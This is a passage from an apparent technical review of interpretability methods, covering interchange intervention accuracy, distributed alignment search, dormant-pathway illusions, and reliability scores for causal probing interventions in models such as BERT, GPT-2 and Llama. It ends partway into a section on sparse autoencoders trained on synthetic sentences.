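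Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the outputs agree:

IIA = E_{i∼P} [ 1{ output of τ(L_i) = output of H_ω(i) } ]

P is a probability distribution over interventions, E is the average over that distribution, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In practice, a researcher draws pairs of base and source inputs, performs the swap on each pair and reports the share of pairs for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and source were always the same input, IIA would be the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree without a swap.

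IIA also distinguishes between cases in the small networks with z = ±1. The proposed algorithm stores z in a variable Z and outputs Z, so after a swap the output should be the source's z. All figures are percentages.

| Representation | Network's output | Probe accuracy | Network's accuracy after zeroing | IIA, all pairs | IIA, pairs with different z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | sign(h2) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
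| h2 | sign(h2) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| h1 | sign(h1 + h2) | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| h1 and h2 together | sign(h1 + h2) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| h3 | sign(h3·h2) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| c | sign(c·cz) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The unread copy h1 gets an IIA of 50% because half of the pairs have the same z, and for those the output should not change anyway. Counting only pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change is therefore more informative. Zeroing the coin flip c does damage, but swapping it gives the predicted answer only half the time, as expected by chance. The damage did not come from losing a representation of z at c.

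Interchange interventions detect only components whose values differ between inputs. In the table, swapping the constant h3 never changes anything, although the network cannot work without it.

### Probes and swaps at the same locations

Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on a logical-inference task with sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A tree-shaped algorithm generated the labels by finding the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the two sentences. A version of BERT trained on the task scored 88.5% on the test set, while a recurrent network scored 46.3%.

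The researchers asked whether these networks computed the same intermediate relations as the algorithm, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and swapped activations between all one million ordered pairs. At each location, they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the answer the algorithm predicted, requiring that at least one swap change the answer. These sets were substantial in BERT for almost all the relations tested, but much smaller in the recurrent network.

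They also trained linear probes at the same locations. The probes for the relation between the object noun phrases succeeded at nearly every location, and subtracting the accuracy on a control task did not change this pattern. The swaps succeeded at only a few locations, and the best was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. At most locations, therefore, a probe could read the relation, but swapping the activation did not have the predicted effect.

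The control task could not have resolved this disagreement. Phrases can combine in so many ways that the control probes scored near chance, so subtracting their accuracy lowered all the scores by about the same amount. Words such as "every" and "not" had so few combinations that the control probes memorised them all, and control-task selectivity was close to zero.

A swap can fail because the location holds a copy of the relation that the model does not use. It can also fail because several positions hold the relation and changing one is not enough, as with h1 in the network with output sign(h1 + h2). In BERT's last layer, the first explanation must be right for most positions, because the classifier reads only one. Elsewhere, the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

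The positive results are also limited. The algorithm held only on subsets of the examples, and the researchers chose both the subsets and the locations because the swaps worked there. The comparison is good evidence that probes find a property at many more locations than those where changing it controls the answer, but weaker evidence that BERT follows the algorithm on examples outside those subsets.

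### Searching for the right direction

Swapping individual neurons can fail if a variable lies along a direction that mixes several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x1 and x2", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

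n1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

n2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The network answers "true" if n1 + n2 exceeds 1.8, which is right for all four inputs. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If n1 represents x1, replacing the base's n1 with the source's should change the answer to "true". But n1 becomes 0.60 and n2 stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still "false". If we first rotate the two neurons back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are exactly x1 and x2, and every swap gives the predicted answer.

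Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, a variable in it, a location in the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Rotate the base and source activations with the same matrix, which starts out random.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, then rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction, using cross-entropy.
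5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights frozen, and repeat with other pairs.

With k = 1 and a direction v of length 1, the swap turns the base activation h_b into

h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v

where h_s is the source activation. The original method needs a separate search over k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search by learning a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate.

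A researcher can also use this formula to test a linear probe's direction. Unlike probing, DAS trains the direction to produce the right output after a swap.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that had learned the task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer for the algorithm that checks each pair separately. The best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%, and chance is about 50%. They then applied DAS to a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". IIA was again 100% for an algorithm with one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two words, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 60%.

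A second search showed that these two perfect scores had different explanations. Within each learned subspace, the researchers looked for a smaller one that held the identity of a single object or word. They found none in the network that compared pairs, where IIA stayed at about 51%, but in BERT they found one with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The BERT subspace that had seemed to hold the relation between "taxi" and "car" mostly held the two words themselves. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish a subspace that holds the relation from one that holds the words.

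The reported scores come from the pairs used for training and from the best of three runs, so they may be somewhat too high. The researchers also ran DAS on random networks that could not do the task. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. DAS therefore needs a comparison with random networks for the same reason that probes do.

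### Erasure and steering in the same terms

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe concept erasure with an algorithm that has three variables: the input, the output and a switch. While the switch is 0, the algorithm gives the same output as the network. Erasing a concept sets the switch to 1, and the algorithm then gives a degraded output on inputs for which the concept matters. If an experimenter erases "dog" from a captioning model, for instance, the model should describe pictures of dogs inaccurately and all other pictures as before.

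The erasure matches this algorithm only if it causes the specified errors and no others, which is more than completeness requires. However, the algorithm has no variable for the concept's value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues conclude that ablation can help establish whether a model uses a concept, but does not characterise how the model uses it.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction, for example towards a more positive tone. If an interchange intervention shows that a component holds a variable, a researcher can control the model by setting that component. But successful steering does not show that a component holds a variable, because steering can produce activations that no input would, and it can work on a component that is the same for every input. For example, setting the constant h3 to −1 reverses every answer of the network with output sign(h3·h2),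 but an interchange intervention on h3 has no effect because it replaces the value with an identical one.

The theory can still describe steering if ω translates steering interventions instead of interchange interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues warn that an analysis without interchange interventions will not show how the network reasons, although it may show how to control it.

### Dormant pathways

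When a researcher swaps only one direction, the edited activation combines part of the source activation with the rest of the base activation, and it's possible that no input would ever produce that combination. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

In their example, a network takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2 times the second coordinate plus the third, so it returns x. The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning that it tracks x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third carries x to the output.

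Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, and swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates. The two activations differ along v only because their first coordinates differ, and the swap spreads this difference over the first two coordinates. It changes (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds for any two numbers, so IIA is 100%, although v leaves out the coordinate that normally carries x to the output.

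Removing v is no more reliable a test than swapping its value. Projecting v out of (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. So v predicts x and passes both the removal test and every swap test.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The model finds the right name partly by tracking which name came first. Earlier work had located this signal in attention heads and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to search that MLP for a direction that carried the signal. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% means no change and more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

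| What they swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All activations inside the MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that the MLP's output weights can read | 13.5% |
| The part that they cannot read | 0% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| A learned direction in that residual stream | 140.7% |

Swapping everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the original preference, while swapping one direction removed almost half of it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect, even though that part does nothing alone. MLPs have many disconnected directions. This MLP has 3,072 internal values but an output of only 768, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions cannot affect the output. In the residual stream, where the signal is known to pass, swapping the whole activation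 and swapping the learned direction both worked. Makelov and colleagues regard the learned direction there as a genuine success for DAS.

Researchers dispute whether the direction in the MLP is an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues rejected this interpretation in 2024. Makelov and colleagues themselves acknowledge one reason for doubt. In their three-coordinate example, we can rotate the axes so that v becomes the coordinate that carries x and the original third coordinate becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Which direction counts as genuine therefore depends on the axes. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

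Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the MLP holds two real representations that normally cancel each other out. They argue that, if it did, nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a signal would have to contain such a pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid having to decide which direction is genuine. They compare the effect of the learned direction with that of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w contain the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. For small changes,

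effect of swapping along d ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

effect of swapping everything ≈ w·Δ

where d has length 1. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole vector has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole vector has no effect, but swapping only along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern.

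A loss that keeps falling as the effect grows will tend to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen language models at the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they started from the same random directions but trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the median effect was within 3% of that target.

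In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with a swap at another position. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Many of the learned directions worked partly by drawing more attention to the edited position. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the amount by which DAS exceeded whole-activation swaps, but only 10% of the effect of the swaps themselves.

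Despite these results, a large effect from a direction learned with DAS still shows that the model can respond to a change along that direction. To argue that information about the property normally passes through that location, however, a researcher should also show that swapping the whole activation has a comparable effect. IIA can hide a difference between the two effects because it counts only whether the answer changed. If swapping the whole activation already changes the answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

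### How flexible the map may be

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps between activations and variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable invertible map, and sets aside one subspace for activity that does not matter to behaviour. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. A perfect match found with such maps would therefore give no information about the network.

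The adding network with output g2 shows how a map can produce the match between a network and an algorithm. Swapping g1 had no effect because the network adds all three numbers in one step. We can instead describe the same activations by the coordinates g1, g2 − g1 and g3. The base input (1, 2, 3) then gives (3, 3, 3), and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives (9, 6, 6). Swapping the first coordinate gives (9, 3, 3). Converting back to the original values gives g2 = 9 + 3 = 12, so the network outputs 12, as the two-step algorithm predicts.

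The swap now succeeds for every pair of inputs, although the network still never adds x + y to z as a separate step. The conversion back to the original coordinates does that addition. This map is linear but not a rotation, and no rotation of the three values passes the test for every pair.

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though they mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. The lack of examples in large models supports linear maps, but perhaps only weakly, since most researchers have searched only with linear maps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, and would use experiments to find out which maps are useful.

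Sutter and colleagues argue that unless the map is restricted to linear functions, there is no principled way to balance its complexity against its accuracy. Probing has a similar difficulty, since a large enough probe can learn the task itself. The linear restriction may not fully solve the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues sometimes found an IIA higher than the network's own accuracy with a linear map and suggested that the map may have learned part of the task.

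### Agreement on the tested inputs

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. An experiment with a large network tests only a sample of these interventions, and its conclusions depend on how the researcher chose the input pairs.

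Suppose a researcher tests the one-step adding network only with pairs in which the base and source have the same z. Swapping g2 then gives the source's x + y plus the shared z, as the two-step algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100% and g2 looks like S. A single pair with different values of z would reveal the mistake, but more pairs with matching z would not. Pairs are therefore most useful when rival algorithms predict different outputs for them.

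In BERT, the rival hypothesis was that the subspace held two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping the whole subspace would produce the same outputs under either hypothesis, so more of these swaps would not have distinguished them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had to swap one word's part of the subspace on its own to find out which was right.

### What counts as an intervention on a variable

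Changing many neurons at once, along a direction found by training, is less obviously an intervention on a single variable than setting one neuron to a chosen value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose two conditions for such changes to count as interventions on variables. Interventions on different variables must have the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable must cancel any earlier one on it.

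Swaps along perpendicular directions meet both conditions. Adding a steering vector does not meet the second, because adding it twice moves the activation twice as far. But the conditions also permit swaps in the coordinates g1, g2 − g1 and g3, since we can set each of these without changing the others. The conditions therefore ensure that the experimenter can change the variables separately, even if the network does not compute with them separately.

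Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat the choice of map and permitted interventions as parts of the same question. Allowing only individual neurons seems too strict, because the rotated network would then not count as computing "and" from x1 and x2, while allowing every invertible map seems too loose. Rotations give the intuitive answer for both small networks, but this does not show that they are the right choice for a language model.

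| Maps allowed | Rotated "and" network passes the swap test for x1 | One-step adding network passes the swap test for x + y |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons only | No | No |
| Rotations | Yes | No |
| Any invertible linear map | Yes | Yes |

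## Checking whether an intervention did what was intended

Removal and replacement experiments both depend on the edit working as intended. Suppose a researcher changes the subject of "The girl with the keys … the door" from singular to plural in BERT's activations, and BERT still fills the gap with "locks" instead of "lock". BERT may not use the information about number that the researcher tried to change, or the edit may have left that information in place. If the output changes, the edit may have altered something besides number. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to measure what the edit did to the activations.

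*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2025) proposes scores for an intervention's completeness (how thoroughly it changes the targeted property) and its selectivity (how little it changes other properties).

### Validation probes

Researchers cannot directly observe which grammatical number BERT encodes for a subject, so Canby and colleagues estimate it with a validation probe. They train this probe on unedited activations and do not use it to make the edit. They then apply it to the edited activation and record the probability it assigns to each value.

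An early version of *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* used 40% of the sentences to train the validation probes, another 40% to train the probes that build the edits, and the rest for testing. The researchers selected the validation probes' training sentences so that the targeted property and the other property were uncorrelated. Otherwise a probe for one could rely partly on the other, which is how INLP damaged classifiers that never used the property it removed. The validation probes were small neural networks, because Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the most accurate probe available seems to apply here. The aim is to detect any change in the information, not to find out how much the model originally encoded.

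The researchers never retrain a validation probe on edited activations. The rest of the model is frozen and cannot learn to read a property in a new form, so they want the probe to have the same limitation. Earlier criticism of removal methods mostly concerned whether a model could recover a property after further training. That matters for hiding somebody's gender from a classifier, but less for explaining what a frozen model already does.

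### From probabilities to scores

Let P be the validation probe's prediction before the edit, P̂ its prediction afterwards, and P* the prediction that a perfect edit would produce. The total variation distance between two predictions,

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they put all their probability on different values.

A counterfactual edit replaces one value with another, so P* gives the new value probability 1. Its intervention completeness is

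C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*).

If the property has only two values, C is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the new one. A nullifying edit should instead leave the probe with no preference, so P* gives all k values the same probability. In that case

C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*),

where the extra factor makes the scale run from 0 to 1. If an eraser is meant to remove grammatical number and the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, then δ is 0.4 and C is 0.2.

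Intervention selectivity compares the predictions for a property that the edit should have left alone:

S = 1 − δ(P̂, P) / m

Here m is the largest distance the prediction could have moved from its starting value. Suppose the edit targets "girl", and the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The prediction moved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so S is 0.75. With several untargeted properties, S is the average over them.

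Canby and colleagues average C and S over the test sentences and combine them into a reliability score, their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit with C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 has a reliability R of 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. A counterfactual edit that changes nothing has S = 1, but if the validation probe still gives the old value a probability of 0.99, then C = 0.01 and R is only about 0.02. The ordinary average of C and S would be about 0.5.

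### Changing the number of a subject

The test task is subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences. The targeted property is the grammatical number of the subject ("girl"), which alone should determine the verb's form. The untargeted property is the grammatical number of a noun between the subject and the verb ("keys"). About 83% of the sentences have no such noun, so only the rest can contribute to S.

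In BERT's last layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4%. Always guessing "singular" for the other noun would be right about 81.5% of the time, so the second probe is fairly weak. The intervention selectivity scores depend on this probe, which tests only one property, and an edit could damage information about tense or word meaning without changing the scores.

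The study compared six methods. INLP and RLACE are linear erasers. RLACE finds the directions to remove by training a probe and a projection against each other, with the projection optimized to make the probe fail.

AlterRep is a linear counterfactual method that reuses INLP's probes. It removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe directions, then adds that part back, pointing towards the desired value and multiplied by a strength α. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), INLP subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). To reverse the value with α = 1, AlterRep subtracts (1.2, 1.6) again, which gives (−0.4, −2.2) and changes w·h from 10 to −10. With α = 0.1, the result is (0.68, −0.76), and w·h is −1, only just across the boundary.

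The other three methods are gradient-based and nonlinear. They take a probe with hidden layers and search for a small change to the activation that makes the probe predict the new value. The simplest, FGSM, takes one step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(gradient of the probe's loss)

The loss uses the new value as the target, and every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and keeps each coordinate's total change within ε, and AutoAttack combines several such searches. Researchers developed these methods to create adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes.

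### Results for BERT's last layer

The table gives scores from *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | Type of edit | Intervention completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
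| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, nullifying | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, nullifying | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Every method has a strength setting: ε for the gradient-based edits, α for AlterRep, and the number of removed directions for the erasers. Raising it generally increased C and lowered S. With a large enough ε, the gradient-based edits changed the subject's number completely, but they also damaged the other noun's number so much that their reliability was no better. FGSM's reliability peaked at ε = 0.112. The two erasers did the least damage to the other noun, probably because they were designed to avoid side effects.

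The contrast between INLP and AlterRep is surprising because they use the same probes. The researchers suggest that the problem is nullifying a property, as INLP does. When an edit changes "girl" from singular to plural, the resulting activation can resemble the one that BERT computes for a sentence about girls. But every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so no natural activation corresponds to a successful erasure. The validation probe then has to classify an activation unlike any in its training data.

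The formulas may also make nullifying edits look worse than they are. A counterfactual edit can overshoot without penalty, but a nullifying edit has to leave the probe at almost exactly 50%. Suppose an edit leaves the validation probe with a score of 3 in favor of "plural", which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. C is then 0.95 if the goal was to make the subject plural, but only 0.09 if the goal was to erase number.

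The choice of a uniform target also affects the score. About 70% of the subjects in the test set were singular, so an eraser that made the validation probe fall back on this base rate would score 0.60 instead of 1. The researchers defend the uniform target by arguing that there is no reason to expect a probe to fall back on the base rate when it was not trained on erased activations.

A similar asymmetry appears with a different kind of edit. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) changed the activity of MLP neurons selective for psychological concepts and used probes to measure the intended shift and the spillover to other concepts. Boosting the neurons for the desired concept produced a shift with almost no spillover. Suppressing the neurons for the current concept weakened the evidence for it but did not push the probe towards any particular alternative. With suppression, the intended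 shift was about a quarter as large as the total spillover. Combining the two edits worked better than either alone.

### What changed in the published version

The 2024 drafts drew a strong conclusion against nullifying interventions from the BERT results. One had "the Plight of Nullifying Interventions" in its subtitle, and its abstract suggested that these methods may not be effective for causal probing. The version Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 no longer lists this among its main findings. It keeps two earlier findings, the trade-off between C and S and the link between reliability and the model's behaviour. Its third is that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones, which reverses the order of AlterRep and the gradient-based methods in the table.

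The most likely reason is that the later experiments covered more models and layers. The drafts tested only BERT's last layer, and suggested that AlterRep might have done well because representations are unusually linear there. The later experiments added GPT-2 and three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the methods at every layer. AlterRep still beat the gradient-based edits in BERT's later layers, so the original result seems to hold there but not to generalise. For editing a middle layer of a current model, the published ranking is probably a better guide than the 0.83.

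Later layers can also undo an edit to an earlier layer by restoring the original information, as they can after an erasure. The drafts therefore used only the last layer, and the researchers recommend placing validation probes at later layers to check whether a change lasts.

### Reliability and the effect on behaviour

Canby and colleagues also fed the edited activations back into BERT and recorded how far its accuracy at choosing the right verb form fell. Before any edit, that accuracy was 98.62% on the test sentences. The more complete and reliable methods changed BERT's behaviour more, and in the drafts they also changed it more consistently. This is expected if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb and the scores measure what they are supposed to.

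Part of this relationship could arise because the two kinds of edit have different maximum effects, though. If BERT relies on number, a perfect counterfactual edit would reverse nearly every choice and lower accuracy to about 1%, while a perfect nullifying edit would make BERT guess, leaving accuracy at about 50%. Counterfactual edits also had higher reliability in BERT, so they would show larger effects even if both kinds of edit had worked equally well. Comparing different strengths of the same method avoids this problem.

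### HDMI: an edit without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, propose a method called Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), which uses the model's own output scores instead of a probe. To change "The key … on the table" from singular to plural, it raises the margin

L = score("are") − score("is")

by repeatedly moving the activation a small step along the gradient of L. If several words would do, the margin can use the summed scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was".

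At the last layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. The gradient of L is therefore always w_are − w_is, the difference between the two words' output weights. These experiments use 30 steps of size 1, so HDMI adds 30 times this difference to the activation.

Lowering the score for "is" matters. If the weights for "is" were exactly twice those for "are", an edit designed only to raise "are" would raise "is" by twice as much. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dropping "is" from the objective reduced C from 0.94 to 0.74 and left S at 0.81.

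Khorasani and colleagues used the same agreement task and scores as Canby and colleagues. Each cell lists intervention completeness, intervention selectivity and reliability, in that order.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |
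| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |

HDMI had the highest reliability in both models. AlterRep changed the subject's number slightly more thoroughly but did more damage to the other noun's number.

The gradient-based edits did worse than AlterRep in Llama, contrary to Canby and colleagues' general finding. The gradient-based edits may have been too strong to be selective. Khorasani and colleagues tried only three values of ε, and the smallest, 0.5, was more than four times the best value for BERT. This evidence is far from conclusive, because activations have different scales in different models.

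The researchers also tested HDMI on CausalGym, a set of grammatical tasks built from pairs such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", where the next word should be "he" or "she". HDMI had the highest reliability or tied for it on most of these tasks. It did poorly on one task in Llama, where its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM. The untargeted property in these tests was the type of the most recent preposition. On the "he" or "she" task, all four methods had an S of exactly 1 in both models, but that is easy to achieve if the sentences contain no prepositions.

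HDMI chooses the direction of its edit to raise "are" relative to "is", so at the last layer the edit must have that effect, whether or not the model had ever represented the subject as plural. High scores for HDMI therefore do not show that a model uses grammatical number. For this reason, Khorasani and colleagues judge the edits only by validation probes, not by the model's output. Their experiment reverses the usual order by pushing the output towards a plural verb and then checking whether a probe classifies the subject as plural. This approach also needs words that express the property, which are easy to find for number but not for something like the truth of a statement.

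### Using probes to judge probes

Judging edits with probes is somewhat circular when most of the edits also come from probes, because both probes might rely on information that the model doesn't use. This is a particular concern for gradient-based edits, which are designed to fool a probe, since a change that fools one classifier often fools another trained on similar data. Training the two probes on separate sentences prevents them from memorising the same examples, but they could still learn the same shortcut.

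As their main check, Canby and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer comparison for BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes instead of nonlinear ones. The scores and the order of the methods stayed very similar, so they conclude that the differences between linear and nonlinear edits are unlikely to come from the type of validation probe. But AlterRep's lead in BERT's later layers shrank. A nonlinear validation probe can still read the other noun's number from traces that a linear edit leaves intact, whereas a linear probe detects more damage.

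The link with behaviour is more independent evidence, because BERT's output step is not one of the researchers' probes. HDMI's result is also evidence that the scores don't strongly favour edits built from probes, because HDMI was built without a probe and achieved the highest reliability.

None of this guarantees that a validation probe reads the same copy of a property as the model does. In the toy network with h1 = h2 = z and output sign(h2), a linear validation probe trained on both values would normally weight them equally, since they are identical in its training data. Reversing only h1 makes the two values cancel, so the probe assigns each answer a probability of 50% and C is 0.5, even though none of the network's outputs change. Reversing only h2 also gives a C of 0.5, but it makes every output wrong.

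The scores also do not measure whether the model could have produced the edited activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations that differ from natural ones. The difference can be harmless if later layers ignore it, or it can activate a dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so a method that claims to identify them cannot be tested against known answers. Validation probes may not help much. In the dormant-pathway example from Makelov and colleagues, the dormant coordinate is 0 for every ordinary input, so a probe trained on ordinary inputs cannot learn what changing it would do.

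### When the behaviour does not change

INLP's intervention completeness of 0.33 is what we would see if the validation probe still gave about 83% probability to one grammatical number, singular or plural, in every sentence. If BERT had kept choosing the right verbs after such an edit, that would have been very weak evidence that it does not use number, because most of the information may still have been there. A null result is evidence that a model does not use a property only to the extent that the edit would have changed the model's behaviour if it did.

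*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies this reasoning to a direction from a truth probe. Ablating the direction left the model's behaviour unchanged, but the truth value was still fully decodable from the rest of the activation. The paper therefore calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative" and draws no conclusion about whether the model used the truth value. Replacing the whole activation at the same site did change the behaviour, so the model used some of the information there, but that edit changed too many things at once to show which information mattered.

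Sometimes researchers cannot tell whether their method could have worked. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a nonlinear probe estimated how firmly an agent had settled on its next action from the last dozen or so tokens of its reasoning. The Spearman correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. Steering then moved the agent to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. The paper concludes only that the interventions it tried could not reliably write to this representation. No steering direction was known to work in this model, so the researchers had no positive control, which is an edit that should succeed if the set-up can detect an effect.

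A high score from a validation probe does not always make a null result informative. Suppose a researcher multiplies h2 by 0.001 in the network with output sign(h2). A validation probe with a weight of 5 on h2 now gives both answers a probability of almost exactly 50%, so C is above 0.99. But the network still answers every question correctly because the sign of h2 has not changed. Training a new probe on the edited activations would expose the mistake, because the new probe could learn to use the smaller values.

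*Refit the Probe* runs this second check after every ablation. A property often remained readable even after the researchers deleted all the original probe's directions, and in those cases the paper treats large drops in performance as no more interpretable than null results. That seems right for null results but too strict for large drops, which still show that the model needed something the edit removed. The second check can also be too strict, because a retrained probe may recover a property in a form that the frozen model cannot read, so the two checks are most convincing when they agree. If neither check finds the property and the behaviour is still intact, the model probably did not need the property at that point, unless another position or a later layer supplied it again.

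## Tests on tasks where the right answer is known

Nobody knows exactly how a large language model represents grammatical number or truth, so it is hard to check a method's findings about either. Researchers can make checking easier by setting up tests where they already know part of the answer. They can generate sentences whose concepts they choose, use tasks with an obvious intermediate step, or simulate a system whose whole mechanism they know. They can then test whether the features that best predict a concept also control it.

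### Sentences with four known concepts

The sentences in *From Isolation to Entanglement* come from a grammar that picks structures and words at random. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), eleven values in all. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers generated about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

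They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained linear probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations. A probe learns from labels, whereas a sparse autoencoder gets no labels and has to find its own features. The simplest version computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, f is a longer list of feature values, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training minimises

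reconstruction error + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The penalty λ Σ |fᵢ| pushes many feature values to zero, in the hope that each of the few features active on a given text will correspond to one concept. A top-K autoencoder instead keeps only the K largest values, with K = 128 here. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences, so its features describe changes, such as a change from present to past.

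### How well the features predict the concepts

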